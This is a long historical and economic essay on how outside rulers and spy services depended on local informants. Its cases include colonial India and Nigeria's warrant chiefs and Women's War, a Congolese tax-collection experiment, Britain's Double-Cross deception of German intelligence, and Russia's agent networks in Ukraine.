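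Abbattista presents 1857 as the most dramatic of the information panics. This stretches the term, because a panic is alarm at an imagined or exaggerated danger, and in 1857 the British were not alarmed by a real one. But the same ignorance can cause both errors, because an official who cannot tell seditious messages from ordinary ones will fear some harmless messages and ignore some dangerous ones.

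Ignorance is only part of the explanation, however. British officers had known since January that their soldiers suspected the grease on new rifle cartridges of containing cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. One regiment had refused the cartridges in February. The soldiers lived in the Company's barracks and drew its pay, so their grievance was hardly obscure local knowledge. Their commanders misjudged how far the grievance would spread and what else it would set off.

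The rebels used the government's new postal service and printing presses against it, along with older proclamations and placards, as David Arnold notes in his review *All ears to the ground* (Times Higher Education, 1997). The British had one decisive advantage in communication, the electric telegraph, which helped them call in troops from elsewhere. Soldiers from Punjab, where the Company's intelligence had once been poor, helped it retake Delhi.

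Reviewers admired Bayly's book but raised objections that limit how much it can prove. Arnold thought its "reassuringly civilised" picture of British and Indian knowledge meeting was hard to reconcile with the hatred and repression of the period. If soldiers could frighten a district into paying, the government had less need to understand it. Roque found the idea of an information panic loosely defined and the treatment of violence vague. He also noted that Bayly said almost nothing about the Portuguese, who had dealt with Indian informants for two centuries before British rule. Bayly himself doubted that his account would fit southern Africa, where a larger white population depended less on local people for information. His strongest evidence concerns one region, and it shows more clearly that the British used Indian networks than that they would have failed without them.

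### Indirect rule and the places it suited

Frederick Lugard, a soldier who had served in India, conquered the Muslim emirates of northern Nigeria in the first years of the twentieth century. He had too few officers to replace the emirs, so he governed through them. Indirect rule means governing a population through its own rulers or through local rulers appointed for the purpose. Lugard set out his version in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922). Chiefs and British officials were to form a single government. A chief had defined duties, his own court and a treasury that kept part of the tax. A British official, the Resident, advised him, and the government could depose him if he ignored the advice.

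The arrangement required very few government staff. Perham's *Native Administration in Nigeria* (1937) gives figures for Oyo Province in the south-west, which was as large as Denmark and had nearly 1.5 million people. The government posted twelve administrative officers there, with about nine on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 160,000 people. It kept only 47 of its own police in the province. The province's Yoruba already had kings, town councils and courts, and these handled nearly all its legal cases.

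Margery Perham, an Oxford scholar, had travelled in Nigeria for nine months and thought the province strikingly orderly, but she warned that most of her information came from officials. The courts caused serious trouble even in Yoruba country, where rebels in Oyo Province murdered two court messengers and destroyed two court buildings in 1916. Indirect rule was easier where the British had real kings to work through, but even there the government might not hear about complaints in time.

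### Chiefs by appointment

In 1914 Lugard joined the north and south of Nigeria under one government and extended his northern principles to the south. They were hard to apply in the south-east, where most people were Igbo or Ibibio and few of their rulers had authority beyond a village or group of villages.

A government anthropologist, C. K. Meek, later described one Igbo community, Nsukka, and Perham summarised his findings. A man called Ugu belonged to an extended family of 111 people. Its head, Oyeze, settled disputes with the help of the elders, and his strongest sanction was to bar an offender from the rites of the family's ancestor. Six such families made up a kindred of perhaps 600 or 700 people, with its own senior elder. Three wider groupings stood above the kindred, each looser than the one below. The council of the whole town hardly ever met, and nobody in Nsukka could give an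 order on everyone's behalf.

Oyeze's younger brother held the title of Asogwa, and his duties included representing the family head in all dealings with strangers, including British officers. Because he was the person outsiders could reach most readily, a visiting official could easily have mistaken him for a chief.

The British had been appointing chiefs in the south-east since the 1890s. They gave selected men, known as warrant chiefs, a warrant, or certificate, to sit as judges in a new local court. Some had standing in their own small community but none in the others their court served. Others were pushy men whom an officer had noticed, or rich men who had bribed a public meeting to choose them. Lugard's reforms of 1914 removed the British officers who had presided over the courts, on the theory that Africans should run them. That theory depended on the courts having some basis in local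 custom, and they had almost none.

Power passed to the court clerk because he was always there and understood the forms, while the warrant chiefs attended in rotation and mostly could not read. According to Adewoye's *The Judicial System in Southern Nigeria 1854-1954*, the clerk issued summonses without asking any chief, ordered arrests, controlled the court messengers and passed on the British officer's instructions. He could choose which chiefs would sit and earn a fee, and could threaten them with the officer's displeasure if they reached a verdict he disliked. Some chiefs addressed him as "Master". Clerks also lent money at high interest to people with cases before the court, and by 1928 six clerks in Onitsha Province owned motor cars.

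British officers were supposed to guard against abuse by reviewing cases, but they had to rely largely on the clerk's own notes. One officer estimated in 1937 that the notes in his division recorded the evidence correctly in no more than fifteen per cent of cases. Officers also hesitated to overturn verdicts because they feared weakening the chiefs' prestige. When they could not understand the record, they often upheld a decision that rested on one party's willingness to swear an oath.

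The clerk's power came from being the only regular channel between the court and the officer. Each order he carried made people more anxious to please him, and each person who paid him had a reason to keep quiet about it. He could mislead the officer just by leaving things out, without inventing reports as some wartime spies later did for their employers. Cortés had been safer from this kind of deception because he had rival informants in his camp.

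Other channels existed, but officials sometimes closed them. Professional letter-writers drafted petitions for people who could not write. When one of them, Yehorogba of Bonny, wrote to the district officer about who should receive timber royalties, the officer had him arrested and convicted on a trumped-up charge. The Supreme Court later set aside his eighteen-month sentence. Lugard's reforms had also kept lawyers out of most of these courts, partly to save litigants from ruinous fees. Shutting out lawyers and jailing letter-writers made officers more dependent on their clerks.

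The government in Lagos was only partly deceived. In 1922 a senior official toured the region and reported that Britain was really administering it through semi-educated Africans, many of whom were strangers to the people they controlled. He called the court messengers "licensed libertines". Officers in the south-east resented the report, but the governor, Hugh Clifford, took up its criticisms and wanted to restore the original form of government. His officers first had to find out what that had been, but few of them spoke the local languages, and routine work filled their days.

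### The Women's War

The government began its reform with a tax to fund local treasuries like those in the north. The rate was about 2.5 per cent of a farmer's estimated income, and officers needed a count of the men to collect it. In the part of Owerri Province where the later trouble started, they hid the purpose of the count and let people believe it was only a census, which avoided resistance at the time. In 1928 officers collected the tax across the south-east without serious disorder, and the government congratulated itself.

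Late in 1929 a district officer told Okugo, the warrant chief of Oloko, to reassess his people's wealth. Okugo's count included women, children and livestock. The women met and agreed to wait until they had definite news from one person that they were to be taxed. They also visited all the chiefs, and each admitted counting. Then, on 23 November according to History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out*, one of Okugo's messengers clashed with a married woman named Nwanyeruwa. In Perham's account, he ordered her to count her goats and sheep, she asked him, "Was your mother counted?", and they seized each other by the throat.

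Women from the surrounding area danced round the messenger's house all night, then mobbed Okugo and demanded his cap of office. More than ten thousand camped outside the district office until a court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison for assault. British officers kept assuring them that women would pay no tax. Fifty women took a train to Port Harcourt to ask the Resident in person, but they still did not believe it, because officials had lied when they last denied that a count meant a tax.

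The protest spread through the markets, where women traders met every few days, and through messengers who carried palm leaves as a call for help. British officers knew very little about the women's associations that made this possible. At Utu Etim Ekpo the crowd wore young ferns round their heads, which almost every African witness took as a sign of war but no European present understood.

The disturbed area covered about 6,000 square miles and held some two million people. Women attacked the local courts in sixteen places and burned or wrecked most of them. They also looted shops and opened prisons, but seriously injured nobody. At Opobo they questioned the district officer about his notes, made him sign their demands and asked for six typed copies. The crowd grew and pressed against the fence, some women struck at him with sticks, and soldiers fired. Perham counts 32 dead and dying there,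 and 18 dead at Utu Etim Ekpo, where troops had used a Lewis gun.

The British government at first miscounted the people it had killed. In January 1930 a minister told the House of Commons that six people had died at Abak, four at Utu Etim Ekpo and 38 at Opobo (Hansard, 1930).

### What the inquiries found

A first commission of two officials took less than a month to clear everyone who had ordered troops to fire. The public outcry led to a second commission of six members, including two African barristers, which toured the region and heard 485 witnesses. It found that the main cause was the belief that women were about to be taxed, and that hatred of the courts was another important cause. It also found that the women disbelieved official denials because of the earlier concealment. Hansard records an MP telling the Commons that the commission had judged eight of the thirteen shootings it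 examined unjustified.

No officer was punished, and the colonial secretary declined to say that any particular shooting had been unnecessary. He did conclude that taxing people whose society nobody had properly studied had been premature. Britain had been governing the region for about thirty years by then, but he wrote that "little is known even now of large portions of the south-eastern provinces".

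Officials finally began to investigate how Igbo, Ibibio and neighbouring communities governed themselves. By the end of 1934 they had written 199 reports, though most of the investigators still could not speak the local languages. The government abolished the warrant chiefs and brought in courts that followed older institutions more closely. British Online Archives' *The Women's War in Colonial Nigeria, 1929* dates the abolition to 1930 and adds that some women gained seats on the courts. *The Women's War of 1929* (Falola and Paddock, 2011) dates the change in the political system to 1933.

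They also dispute that the war was mainly a misunderstanding. In their view, the women wanted to remove the British from power and kept protesting through the 1930s. They urge caution about the women's testimony to the commission, because witnesses had to consider how officials and their own communities would react. A woman facing a colonial judge had good reason to talk about a mistaken rumour instead of an attempt to end colonial rule. Some still spoke plainly, including women at Owerrinta who told court members that all white men should go home and that the women would then pull up the railway.

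Better information could have achieved only so much. An officer who understood the markets and the palm leaves might have foreseen the protest, and an honest count in 1926 might have made later denials believable, but neither would have made people want the tax, the courts or British rule.

### How much ignorance cost

The British still governed India for ninety years after the rebellion of 1857, and south-eastern Nigeria for over thirty after the Women's War. Troops and police brought the Nigerian protest under control within about a month. One could therefore argue that poor knowledge made ruling more expensive and much more brutal, but not impossible.

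The reply is largely right, but it leaves out some of the losses. Parliament transferred the East India Company's governing powers to the Crown in 1858, the year after the rebellion began. British rule continued, but that would not help an outsider in the Company's position, which could still lose its own power. British rule also survived because Britain could bring in troops from outside the rebel districts and find Indians willing to fight on its side. A ruler without such reserves might have been overthrown the first time it was so badly informed.

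The British could also govern with little local knowledge because they usually asked for little. They could leave most people alone as long as the roads were peaceful and the palm oil trade was steady. In the south-east, they got into their worst trouble when they tried to assess individual households for tax, which was where their knowledge was poorest. An experiment in the Congolese city of Kananga has since measured how much a state gains when chiefs collect such a tax. Its result may not apply to the south-east, because the Kananga chiefs knew their neighbours, while many warrant chiefs had authority over people who had never accepted them.

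A government's survival for decades is also weak evidence that it understands its position. Perham was among the best-informed outsiders in Nigeria, and in 1937 she wrote that unity and parliamentary government there would be "very distant". Nigeria became independent in 1960. In a new introduction to her book in 1961, she admitted that she had never imagined the new political parties would bring about unity from above, and that she might have relied too much on what the administrators told her.

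## A tax experiment in Kananga, Congo

In 2018 the government of Kasaï-Central, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, compared different kinds of property tax collector by assigning them at random to 356 neighbourhoods of its capital, Kananga, a city of more than a million people. The British in Nigeria never made such a comparison, so nobody can say how much local knowledge would have helped them. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues helped to design the Kananga experiment and describe it in *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2021), which the American Economic Review published in 2022.

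The province raised about 30 US cents a year per inhabitant. It had no complete list of the city's properties, and fighting in 2017 had driven many people in and out. The tax was about $2 a year for a house built of mud bricks or similar materials and about $9 for a cement house. Nearly nine-tenths of the 45,162 properties were taxed at the lower rate.

### Doing without, asking and delegating

Collectors worked in pairs and spent a month on each neighbourhood. In the first few days they went from house to house, registered every property, delivered a tax notice and asked for payment. For the rest of the month they could return to any houses they chose. They earned a small fee for each house they registered and about 30% of the money they handed in. A handheld printer issued the receipts and recorded every payment.

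In 110 neighbourhoods, the collectors were agents of the provincial tax ministry, mostly men of about 30 who came in from elsewhere in the city. In another 111, the local city chief collected the tax with an assistant. City chiefs are respected long-term residents, nominated by neighbourhood elders, who settle disputes and organise road repairs without a regular salary. Those in the experiment were 59 on average, were poorer and less educated than the state agents, and trusted the provincial government less.

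In 80 more neighbourhoods, state agents registered the properties and then spent half a day with the chief. They went through the register line by line, with the owners' names and a photograph of each compound, and the chief rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. Chiefs had suggested rating willingness, because they thought ability alone left out something important. The agents then collected the tax without the chief.

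State agents working alone collected the tax from 6.3% of owners, while chiefs did so from 9.5%. Revenue was 44% higher where chiefs collected. In five neighbourhoods where owners had to go to the ministry to pay, only 0.1% did.

Agents who had consulted a chief gained 2.2 points over agents who had not. Dividing 2.2 by 3.2 would suggest that consultation closed two-thirds of the gap, but the two figures come from different sets of neighbourhoods. Fewer people paid as the campaign went on, and the methods did not all run in the same months, so each comparison concentrates on the periods when its methods overlapped. The 3.2-point gap comes from 213 neighbourhoods where state agents worked alone or chiefs collected. A comparison of 267 neighbourhoods covers all three methods at once:

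| Use of local knowledge | Who collected | Share of owners who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Doing without it | State agents alone | 5.2% |
| Asking for it | State agents after consulting the chief | 7.4% |
| Delegating to its holder | City chief | 9.8% |

By this measure, consulting the chiefs achieved about half the gain of delegating to them. That estimate is rough, because the gain from consultation has a margin of error of nearly two points, but the chiefs' lead over the agents who had consulted them is statistically clear.

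### Knowledge or persuasion

A chief might collect more because he knows whom to ask, or because people find him harder to refuse. An outsider can get that knowledge by asking good questions, but can't acquire a chief's standing that way. About four households in ten reported a return visit under either kind of collector, so chiefs did not collect more simply by working harder.

Registration helps separate the two explanations. All collectors had to follow a fixed route from house to house and ask every owner for the tax, so chiefs could not use their knowledge to skip owners who were unlikely to pay. If people found chiefs harder to refuse, chiefs should have collected more at this stage too, but about 0.6% of owners paid under either kind of collector. With so few payments, the test could miss a modest effect, and a chief's displeasure might matter only on a second visit. But the chiefs'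 advantage was also no larger where residents trusted them more, and notices warning that the chief could punish people who failed to pay did not help chiefs more than state agents.

After the campaign, Balán and colleagues tested chiefs and state agents by showing them photographs of randomly chosen property owners and asking for each person's name, job and education. Chiefs who had not collected the tax scored about 70% higher on their own neighbourhoods than state agents did on neighbourhoods where they had never worked. The share of owners who paid was 2.8 percentage points higher when agents had consulted a better-informed chief than when they had consulted a less-informed one, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Where agents had worked without consulting anyone, the chief's score made no difference, as one would expect if his knowledge helped them only when he shared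 it.

The choice of households supports the same conclusion. State agents working alone relied heavily on how good a house looked. Chiefs more often returned to modest houses whose owners had cash, had paid taxes before or thought well of the government. After consulting a chief, agents chose households more as chiefs did, and 79% of them said they had changed their approach because of the chief's advice. Among the households these agents revisited, the chance of payment was about eight percentage points higher for each extra point in the chief's rating of ability to pay.

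In *Local Taxation and Development Finance in the DRC*, Adjisse, Blimpo and Castañeda Dower (2024) re-examined the study and questioned part of this last point. They added 13 facts about each neighbourhood to the calculation that predicts which households will pay. The original team replied that most of the additions only fitted noise, and that its result returned once a standard statistical method discarded them. The dispute does not affect the estimated gain from consultation, which comes from comparing randomly assigned neighbourhoods.

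### What a half-day meeting could not pass on

Balán and colleagues think that much of the remaining revenue gap between chiefs and the agents who consulted them reflects tacit knowledge. They doubt that chiefs held information back, because the households chiefs recommended closely resembled those that other chiefs visited when collecting the tax themselves. The tacit knowledge may include when to visit. Receipts show that chiefs collected a small share of the tax in the evening, when owners may have had more cash, and this could explain about 40% of the remaining gap.

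However, knowledge of when to visit may not be tacit. A chief could tell an agent that a neighbour had been paid that afternoon, but he could not have known it at a meeting three weeks earlier. Hayek's point that local knowledge goes out of date fits this case better. The experiment measures how much a chief can pass on in a single meeting, and an agent who could ask again every day might have done better. Living nearby also helped the chiefs, who had only a short walk to make an evening visit, while the agents had to come by motorcycle taxi.

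State agents could also have made up for some of their ignorance by returning to every house, but that would have cost more than it raised. In neighbourhoods where they worked alone, the willing payers had paid after about 20 days, and from then on sending the agents out cost more than the tax they collected. Repeat visits might be worthwhile for an outsider with much cheaper labour.

The province also tried pairing a chief with a state agent in 50 neighbourhoods, but these teams collected less than chiefs did without an agent. The partners had trouble meeting on time and argued over who should hold the receipt printer and the money.

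### Bribes, costs and who paid

Chiefs took more bribes than state agents. In the final household survey, 1.4% of people under state agents reported paying one, and the share was nearly two percentage points higher where chiefs collected. A larger survey soon after collection found no difference, but comparing what households said they had paid with the official receipts also suggested that chiefs took more. The most common bribe was 1,000 Congolese francs, about 70 US cents, and people nearly always paid it instead of the tax. The collector and the household both gained at the treasury's expense, so neither had much reason to report the bribe. The researchers surveyed households independently and reported their findings to the government. Without those surveys, the ministry would have seen the higher receipts but could easily have missed the bribes.

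Chiefs collected about $2,400 in tax from their 111 neighbourhoods, at a cost of about $2,100 in transport and collectors' pay. State agents collected about $1,900 from their 110 neighbourhoods, at a cost of about $2,800. These totals are not adjusted for timing, so they show a smaller difference in revenue than 44%. The researchers calculated that the government should prefer state agents only if it thought a dollar of bribes did 15 times as much harm as a dollar of net revenue did good.

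All the additional payers owned houses in the $2 band. Chiefs did no better than state agents with owners of cement houses, perhaps because anyone can see that a cement house is worth visiting. Collection by chiefs therefore shifted the tax towards people in poorer houses. The people who paid chiefs did not have lower incomes or less cash than those who paid state agents, though that comparison rests on only 228 households. Chiefs were also more likely to grant elderly and disabled owners their legal exemptions.

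Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Collecting Taxes Erode the Accountability of Informal Leaders?* that chiefs who had collected the tax directed more of the aid in a later programme to poorer households, because going door to door had shown them who was in need. Delegation can therefore widen the gap in knowledge between an intermediary and the government that employs him, since the ministry's own records showed little beyond who had paid.

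### How far the result reaches

Nine in ten owners paid nothing even when the chief came to the door, although the tax was small, a recognised government was collecting it, and the chiefs were willing to help. The experiment left out Nganza, the part of the city worst hit by the violence of 2017, because the government judged it impossible to collect taxes there. An outsider whose authority people reject would find many more places like Nganza. Balán and colleagues make no claim about the countryside, where chiefs have more power and the state can monitor them less closely. They also expect the chiefs' advantage to shrink as tax ministries gain access to records from banks and employers.

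The state agents could only partly check what the chiefs told them. Agents who visited a household on a chief's recommendation would find out if it could not pay, but if he described a prosperous friend as penniless, they would probably never visit the friend and so would not discover the lie.

Informants can also mislead an outsider honestly, by answering a slightly different question. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of choosing aid recipients in 640 Indonesian villages. One predicted each household's spending from a few visible facts about its assets, another asked villagers to rank everyone from richest to poorest, and the third combined the two. By the outsider's definition of poverty, living on less than $2 a day, the asset test was somewhat better at finding the poor than the villagers were, even though they knew everyone. The villagers'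 rankings differed because they had a different idea of poverty, not because local elites had captured the rankings. Villagers were also more satisfied with the lists they had helped to make.

Neighbours did much better at identifying promising small businesses, a task for which records are little help. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) describe how hard it is, even with machine learning, to predict which small firms will grow using the information that support programmes collect. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked small-business owners on the outskirts of Amravati, in India, to rank one another, then gave $100 grants to a random third of them. The grants earned an average return of 9.4% a month, and between 24% and 30% a month for owners whose peers had ranked them in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting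 High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found only a minor coding error.

The rankings became less accurate when people had something to gain from them. Half of the rankers heard beforehand that their answers would influence who received a grant, and they favoured friends and family. Hussam and colleagues found that simple measures could remove much of this bias, such as having people answer in front of other participants or paying them small amounts for answers that matched the community's general view. These measures suit neighbours who each want to help a different friend, but they would work badly against hostile informants who had agreed on a story, because the payments would reward them for repeating it.

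## Spy networks that misled their employers: Germany in the Second World War and Russia in 2022

For most of the Second World War, British officers wrote the reports that Germany's spies in Britain sent home, which kept the reports consistent. In 2022 Russia had many real agents in Ukraine, some of them senior officials, but still badly misjudged how the country would react to an invasion. Both Germany and Russia had found people on the spot and asked them, as an outsider without local knowledge is supposed to do.

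### How Britain took over Germany's spies

The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, wanted to know about British defences, factories and troop movements, and later where the Allies would land in Europe. After France fell in June 1940, travellers could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal, so British officials could screen them easily. The Abwehr sent other spies by parachute or rubber raft.

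*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes what happened to German spies in Britain. Masterman, an Oxford historian who had chaired the committee in charge of their false reports, wrote it in 1945 as a secret report for MI5, the British security service. New spies often carried the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always working for MI5 already. The first of the wartime double agents, a Welsh-born electrical engineer code-named Snow, also helped the codebreakers. According to HistoryNet, his radio exchanges with Hamburg showed them which frequencies, times and message headings the Abwehr, German military intelligence, used, so they could pick out its other traffic. By 1941 they regularly learned from decrypted messages that a new agent was on his way.

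Many captured spies changed sides to save their lives, and a few had wanted to help Britain all along. In *MI5 in World War II*, Andrew puts the number of German agents MI5 turned at 120. Running a single parachutist might take a case officer, a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper. If the Germans told him to report on factories in Wolverhampton, he or a substitute went there and noted what a real spy could have seen, so that he wouldn't get local details wrong.

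The agents also had to send a lot of true information, because the Germans would soon have dropped a spy who was always wrong. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named for the double cross formed by the Roman numeral XX, met every week to decide which facts Britain could safely give away. The Germans spent about £85,000 on their agents over the war.

### Garbo

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, was the most successful double agent, and he began by deceiving the Germans on his own. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, British officials turned him away three times in 1941, so he persuaded the Abwehr in Madrid to send him to London as its spy. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports there using a guidebook, some reference books and a few magazines. The Germans noticed nothing odd when he told them that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

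The British finally brought him to London in April 1942, code-named him Garbo and paired him with Tomás Harris, an MI5 officer who spoke Spanish. Together they invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each. One accurately reported a convoy leaving the Clyde for the North African landings of November 1942. It was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports had been "magnificent".

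The invented network also kept the Germans from seeking real agents. Masterman reasoned that a service already receiving plenty of news would not bother to build a second network. According to MI5's summary of Britain's official history, Garbo sent the Germans in Spain so many reports that they made no further attempt to get agents into Britain.

### Why comparing reports did not help

Cortés could compare the accounts of rival informants. The Germans could also compare reports from a team of agents, but one committee approved everything the team sent. The committee removed glaring contradictions and took care that the reports were not suspiciously alike.

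Suppose an officer thinks any one agent has a one-in-ten chance of working for the enemy. If three unconnected agents report the same thing, the chance that the enemy controls all three is one in a thousand. If an enemy who catches one always catches the others, the chance is still one in ten, and the second and third reports add nothing. An officer who mistakes the second case for the first will underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

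The Germans had other sources besides their agents. Masterman lists aerial reconnaissance, radio interception, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and pre-war knowledge that they could update from the British press. Britain never controlled all of these, but in 1944 it set out dummy landing craft where German aircraft would see them, and it broadcast fake radio traffic for units that did not exist. As a result, two of the best checks on the agents supported the agents' story.

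One set of reports was outside British control. A man in Portugal, whom the British called Ostro, gave the Germans news from agents in England whom he had made up. The Twenty Committee worried that he might guess the right landing place, and its members proposed schemes to eliminate him, none of which worked. Ostro based his reports on rumour and guesswork, so a German officer who used them to check Garbo's would have been comparing two sets of invented reports.

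A comparison also needs someone who wants to find the mistake. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good they seemed. When Berlin doubted an agent, the agent's German controller was always his chief defender. MI5 found that the Germans rarely took the promising recruits it planted for them, but kept trusting second-rate agents they had found themselves. Masterman admitted that British case officers also grew too attached to their own cases.

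German officers could have checked on Garbo without any informant by asking why nobody had located his radio and arrested the operator. In *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, an article on a history blog, Coldspur asks why the Twenty Committee let Garbo transmit so much, when any competent interception service would have done so.

Britain had a much better check on its own work because it could read the Abwehr's messages. The codebreaker Dilly Knox solved the Abwehr's version of the Enigma cipher machine in October 1941, and according to Crypto Museum his section had decrypted 140,800 messages by the end of the war. British officers could see whether an agent's report was passed on to Berlin and whether officers there believed it. The Germans didn't know anyone else was reading these messages, so they had no reason to falsify them.

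Even with this advantage, MI5 took years to accept that it controlled every German agent in the country. The Germans had told one recruit that a contact would approach him if he ordered late breakfasts at a London hotel, which suggested that they had somebody in London. Masterman later thought that MI5's caution had wasted opportunities.

### The deception over Normandy

By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. They tried to make the Germans expect the attack later than it was coming and farther east, near Calais. Once troops were ashore in Normandy, the agents were to present that landing as a diversion. The agents mostly sent small details about camps, units and headquarters, because Masterman expected German staff officers to ignore a spy's guesses and draw their own conclusions. The British wanted them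 to conclude that General Patton had an army group in south-east England ready to attack Calais. Eleven of its divisions, supposedly 150,000 men, did not exist.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Patton's forces had not moved and that the main assault would fall on Calais. MI5 says that the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August, and that their commander-in-chief rejected General Rommel's proposal to send troops from Calais to Normandy. At the end of July, the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

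It is hard to say how much of this the agents achieved. MI5 was describing its own success, and even by its account Hitler had always thought Calais the most likely target, which made him easier to deceive. Masterman refused to divide the credit between the agents, the false radio traffic and the dummy craft. However, a report that MI5 sent Churchill four weeks after the landings is good evidence that the deception as a whole worked. According to the report, as quoted by Andrew, the Germans had intended to move certain divisions from Calais to Normandy but had halted or recalled them because of a possible threat to Calais.

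The system also came close to collapse. In 1943 the British learned that prisoners who knew about the double agents had signalled to internees in another camp, and that Britain had since sent some of those internees home to Germany. At least one agent's case had almost certainly reached the Germans. Nothing happened, and Masterman supposed that German officials had only partly believed the story, if they heard it at all. He also feared defectors from the Abwehr. A defector would name Garbo to the British, the Germans would expect Britain to arrest Garbo, and Garbo's next message would show them that he was under British control.

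### Russia's agents and the plan for Kyiv

In February 2022 Russia wanted to take Kyiv within 72 hours, replace the government and eventually annex the country. One of the fullest accounts is *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), a report for RUSI, a British defence institute. It draws on captured documents and interviews with Ukrainian intelligence and police officials, who were hardly neutral. Danylyuk had also advised the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. Much of what the report says about particular agents comes from accusations by Ukrainian authorities.

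Russia had spent decades building its network. Its services preferred to recruit a few senior people who ran networks of their own, so a policeman who sold information might believe he was helping a Ukrainian official. In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main security service, began expanding its Ukraine section from about two dozen staff to more than 200. They were to work out which agents Russia already had in place and how to use them during an occupation. That autumn, agents met their handlers during short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt.

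Russia's plan resembled the kind of coup Luttwak described, combined with an invasion. Agents would slow the ministries down and persuade local commanders to do nothing. Russian troops would seize the parliament, the central bank and the utilities, and pro-Russian members of parliament would pass resolutions for peace and govern through the existing regional administrations. Russia's helpers in Kyiv were so confident that they had rented flats near the sites its special forces were to work from.

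Parts of the Russian plan worked. On 24 February the guards at the Chornobyl nuclear plant asked its head of security what to do, he advised them to surrender, and Russian troops controlled the site within two hours. Similar things happened across the south. Every Ukrainian general received calls or messages urging him to stay passive, often from a Russian officer he knew. Many middle-ranking officials who worked for Russia stopped answering messages or left their posts, which cut the government off from its troops. But Ukrainian units still fought. Russian planners seem to have assumed that these units would wait for orders, as Russian units would have done.

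### What the FSB heard and what it passed on

A poll that the FSB sponsored a few weeks before the invasion found that 27% of Ukrainians trusted the president's office and 67% did not. Four in ten were unwilling to serve in the army or otherwise resist an invader. Even honest answers could have misled the FSB. In the same poll, 68% trusted the army and about half thought it could repel an invasion. People who distrust their president may dislike a foreign army far more. Most respondents also did not expect an invasion, so they were guessing how they would behave.

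The FSB had also run surveys to prepare for the occupation. Watling and Reynolds (2022), in *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine*, published nine days before the invasion, reported that the surveys focused less on Russia than on particular local politicians. The results could help the FSB choose a mayor, but they couldn't show whether a town would accept one chosen by Russia. RUSI's *The Kaleidoscopic Campaigning of Russia's Special Services* suggests why analysts might have overlooked the difference. In their reports, Russian services often treat a foreign population as having feelings, which its elites can exploit, but no political will of its own.

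The agents were probably less reliable than the polls. Watling and colleagues infer that the agents exaggerated their influence, and former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow had an obvious motive to tell the Kremlin to go ahead. Even an honest agent might have given the wrong answer. A policeman who sold information in 2021 earned extra money at little risk. In February 2022 the same information might help Russian tanks enter his own city, and he might refuse to sell it. His handler could hardly have asked him beforehand whether he would help during an invasion, because only a small group of planners knew about it.

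The FSB then added errors of its own. Its officers had orders to prepare an occupation by a certain date, and nobody had asked them whether it would work. Watling and colleagues describe a habit of overstating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors, citing the FSB's estimate of how many agents would actively help in an invasion. Small exaggerations can compound quickly in such a system. If an agent and three levels of officers above him each overstate a figure by a fifth, it reaches the top at about double its true size. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, the assessment that eventually reached Vladimir Putin was that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops and that the government would quickly collapse.

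Senior intelligence officials did recommend that Putin wait until the summer, because the political unrest that the plan depended on had not happened. The BBC reports that he refused a request for more time from the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. It is therefore hard to blame the whole failure on bad reports, and Watling and colleagues think the decision may have been Putin's personal misjudgement. The Cipher Brief says that he readily accepted the FSB's inaccurate reports, which would have encouraged its officers to send more. But as Watling and colleagues describe it, the officials' warning was that the plan was not ready, which is a much milder objection than saying that Ukrainians would fight.

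Better reports might not have saved the plan. Watling and colleagues think many agents would have collaborated if the army had taken the cities. People with no need to please Putin also misjudged the army. Before the invasion, Watling and Reynolds wrote that, according to most assessments, Russian forces would surround Kyiv within days. But they also wrote that Ukrainians would fight, and that Russia's success depended on political preparations that many Ukrainian officials doubted Russia had made.

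### Control of the occupied towns

The FSB did much better in territory the army held. Russian forces first seized records, including tax, housing, health, school, police and electoral files and the data of utilities and insurers. The FSB used them to work out who lived where, who was related to whom and who had ties to the Ukrainian state. Soldiers then went from house to house, checking residents against the files and looking for uniforms, medals and photographs. The Ukrainian state had made its people legible, in Scott's sense, and the invaders took over the records, much as the Spaniards had taken over the Aztec tribute system.

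Local collaborators supplied information that was missing from the files. Ukrainian officials identified 800 Russian agents in the occupied parts of Kharkiv region, most of them junior officials, some in the forestry commission. They were too junior to hand over a town, but they knew where its documents were kept and could report a head teacher who only pretended to teach the new Russian lessons. From its experience in Chechnya, the FSB reckoned it needed 8% of the population to collaborate, willingly or under duress. Ukrainian intelligence later judged this roughly correct.

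The FSB could also cross-check people's answers here, which the Abwehr never could in Britain. Interrogators began with standard questions, and by a detainee's third session they were comparing his answers with other people's files. Like the Tlaxcalans whom Cortés questioned one by one, detainees could not easily agree on a story. But much of the torture was meant to frighten the victims or put pressure on a relative in an important job, not to get information, and interrogators often asked these victims no questions.

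This kind of violence reduced how much the FSB needed to know. Frightened soldiers detained people on suspicion, and many innocent civilians died as a result. These mistakes harmed residents far more than they harmed the FSB, so it had little reason to correct them.

Agents in the rest of Ukraine also kept reporting, mainly on military targets and power stations. The worst delays came after their reports arrived. A Russian targeting centre combined the reports with satellite intelligence once a day, and a strike could take another day or much longer. Units often attacked targets in the order the files reached them, regardless of importance. Some of the targets had not been military sites for years.

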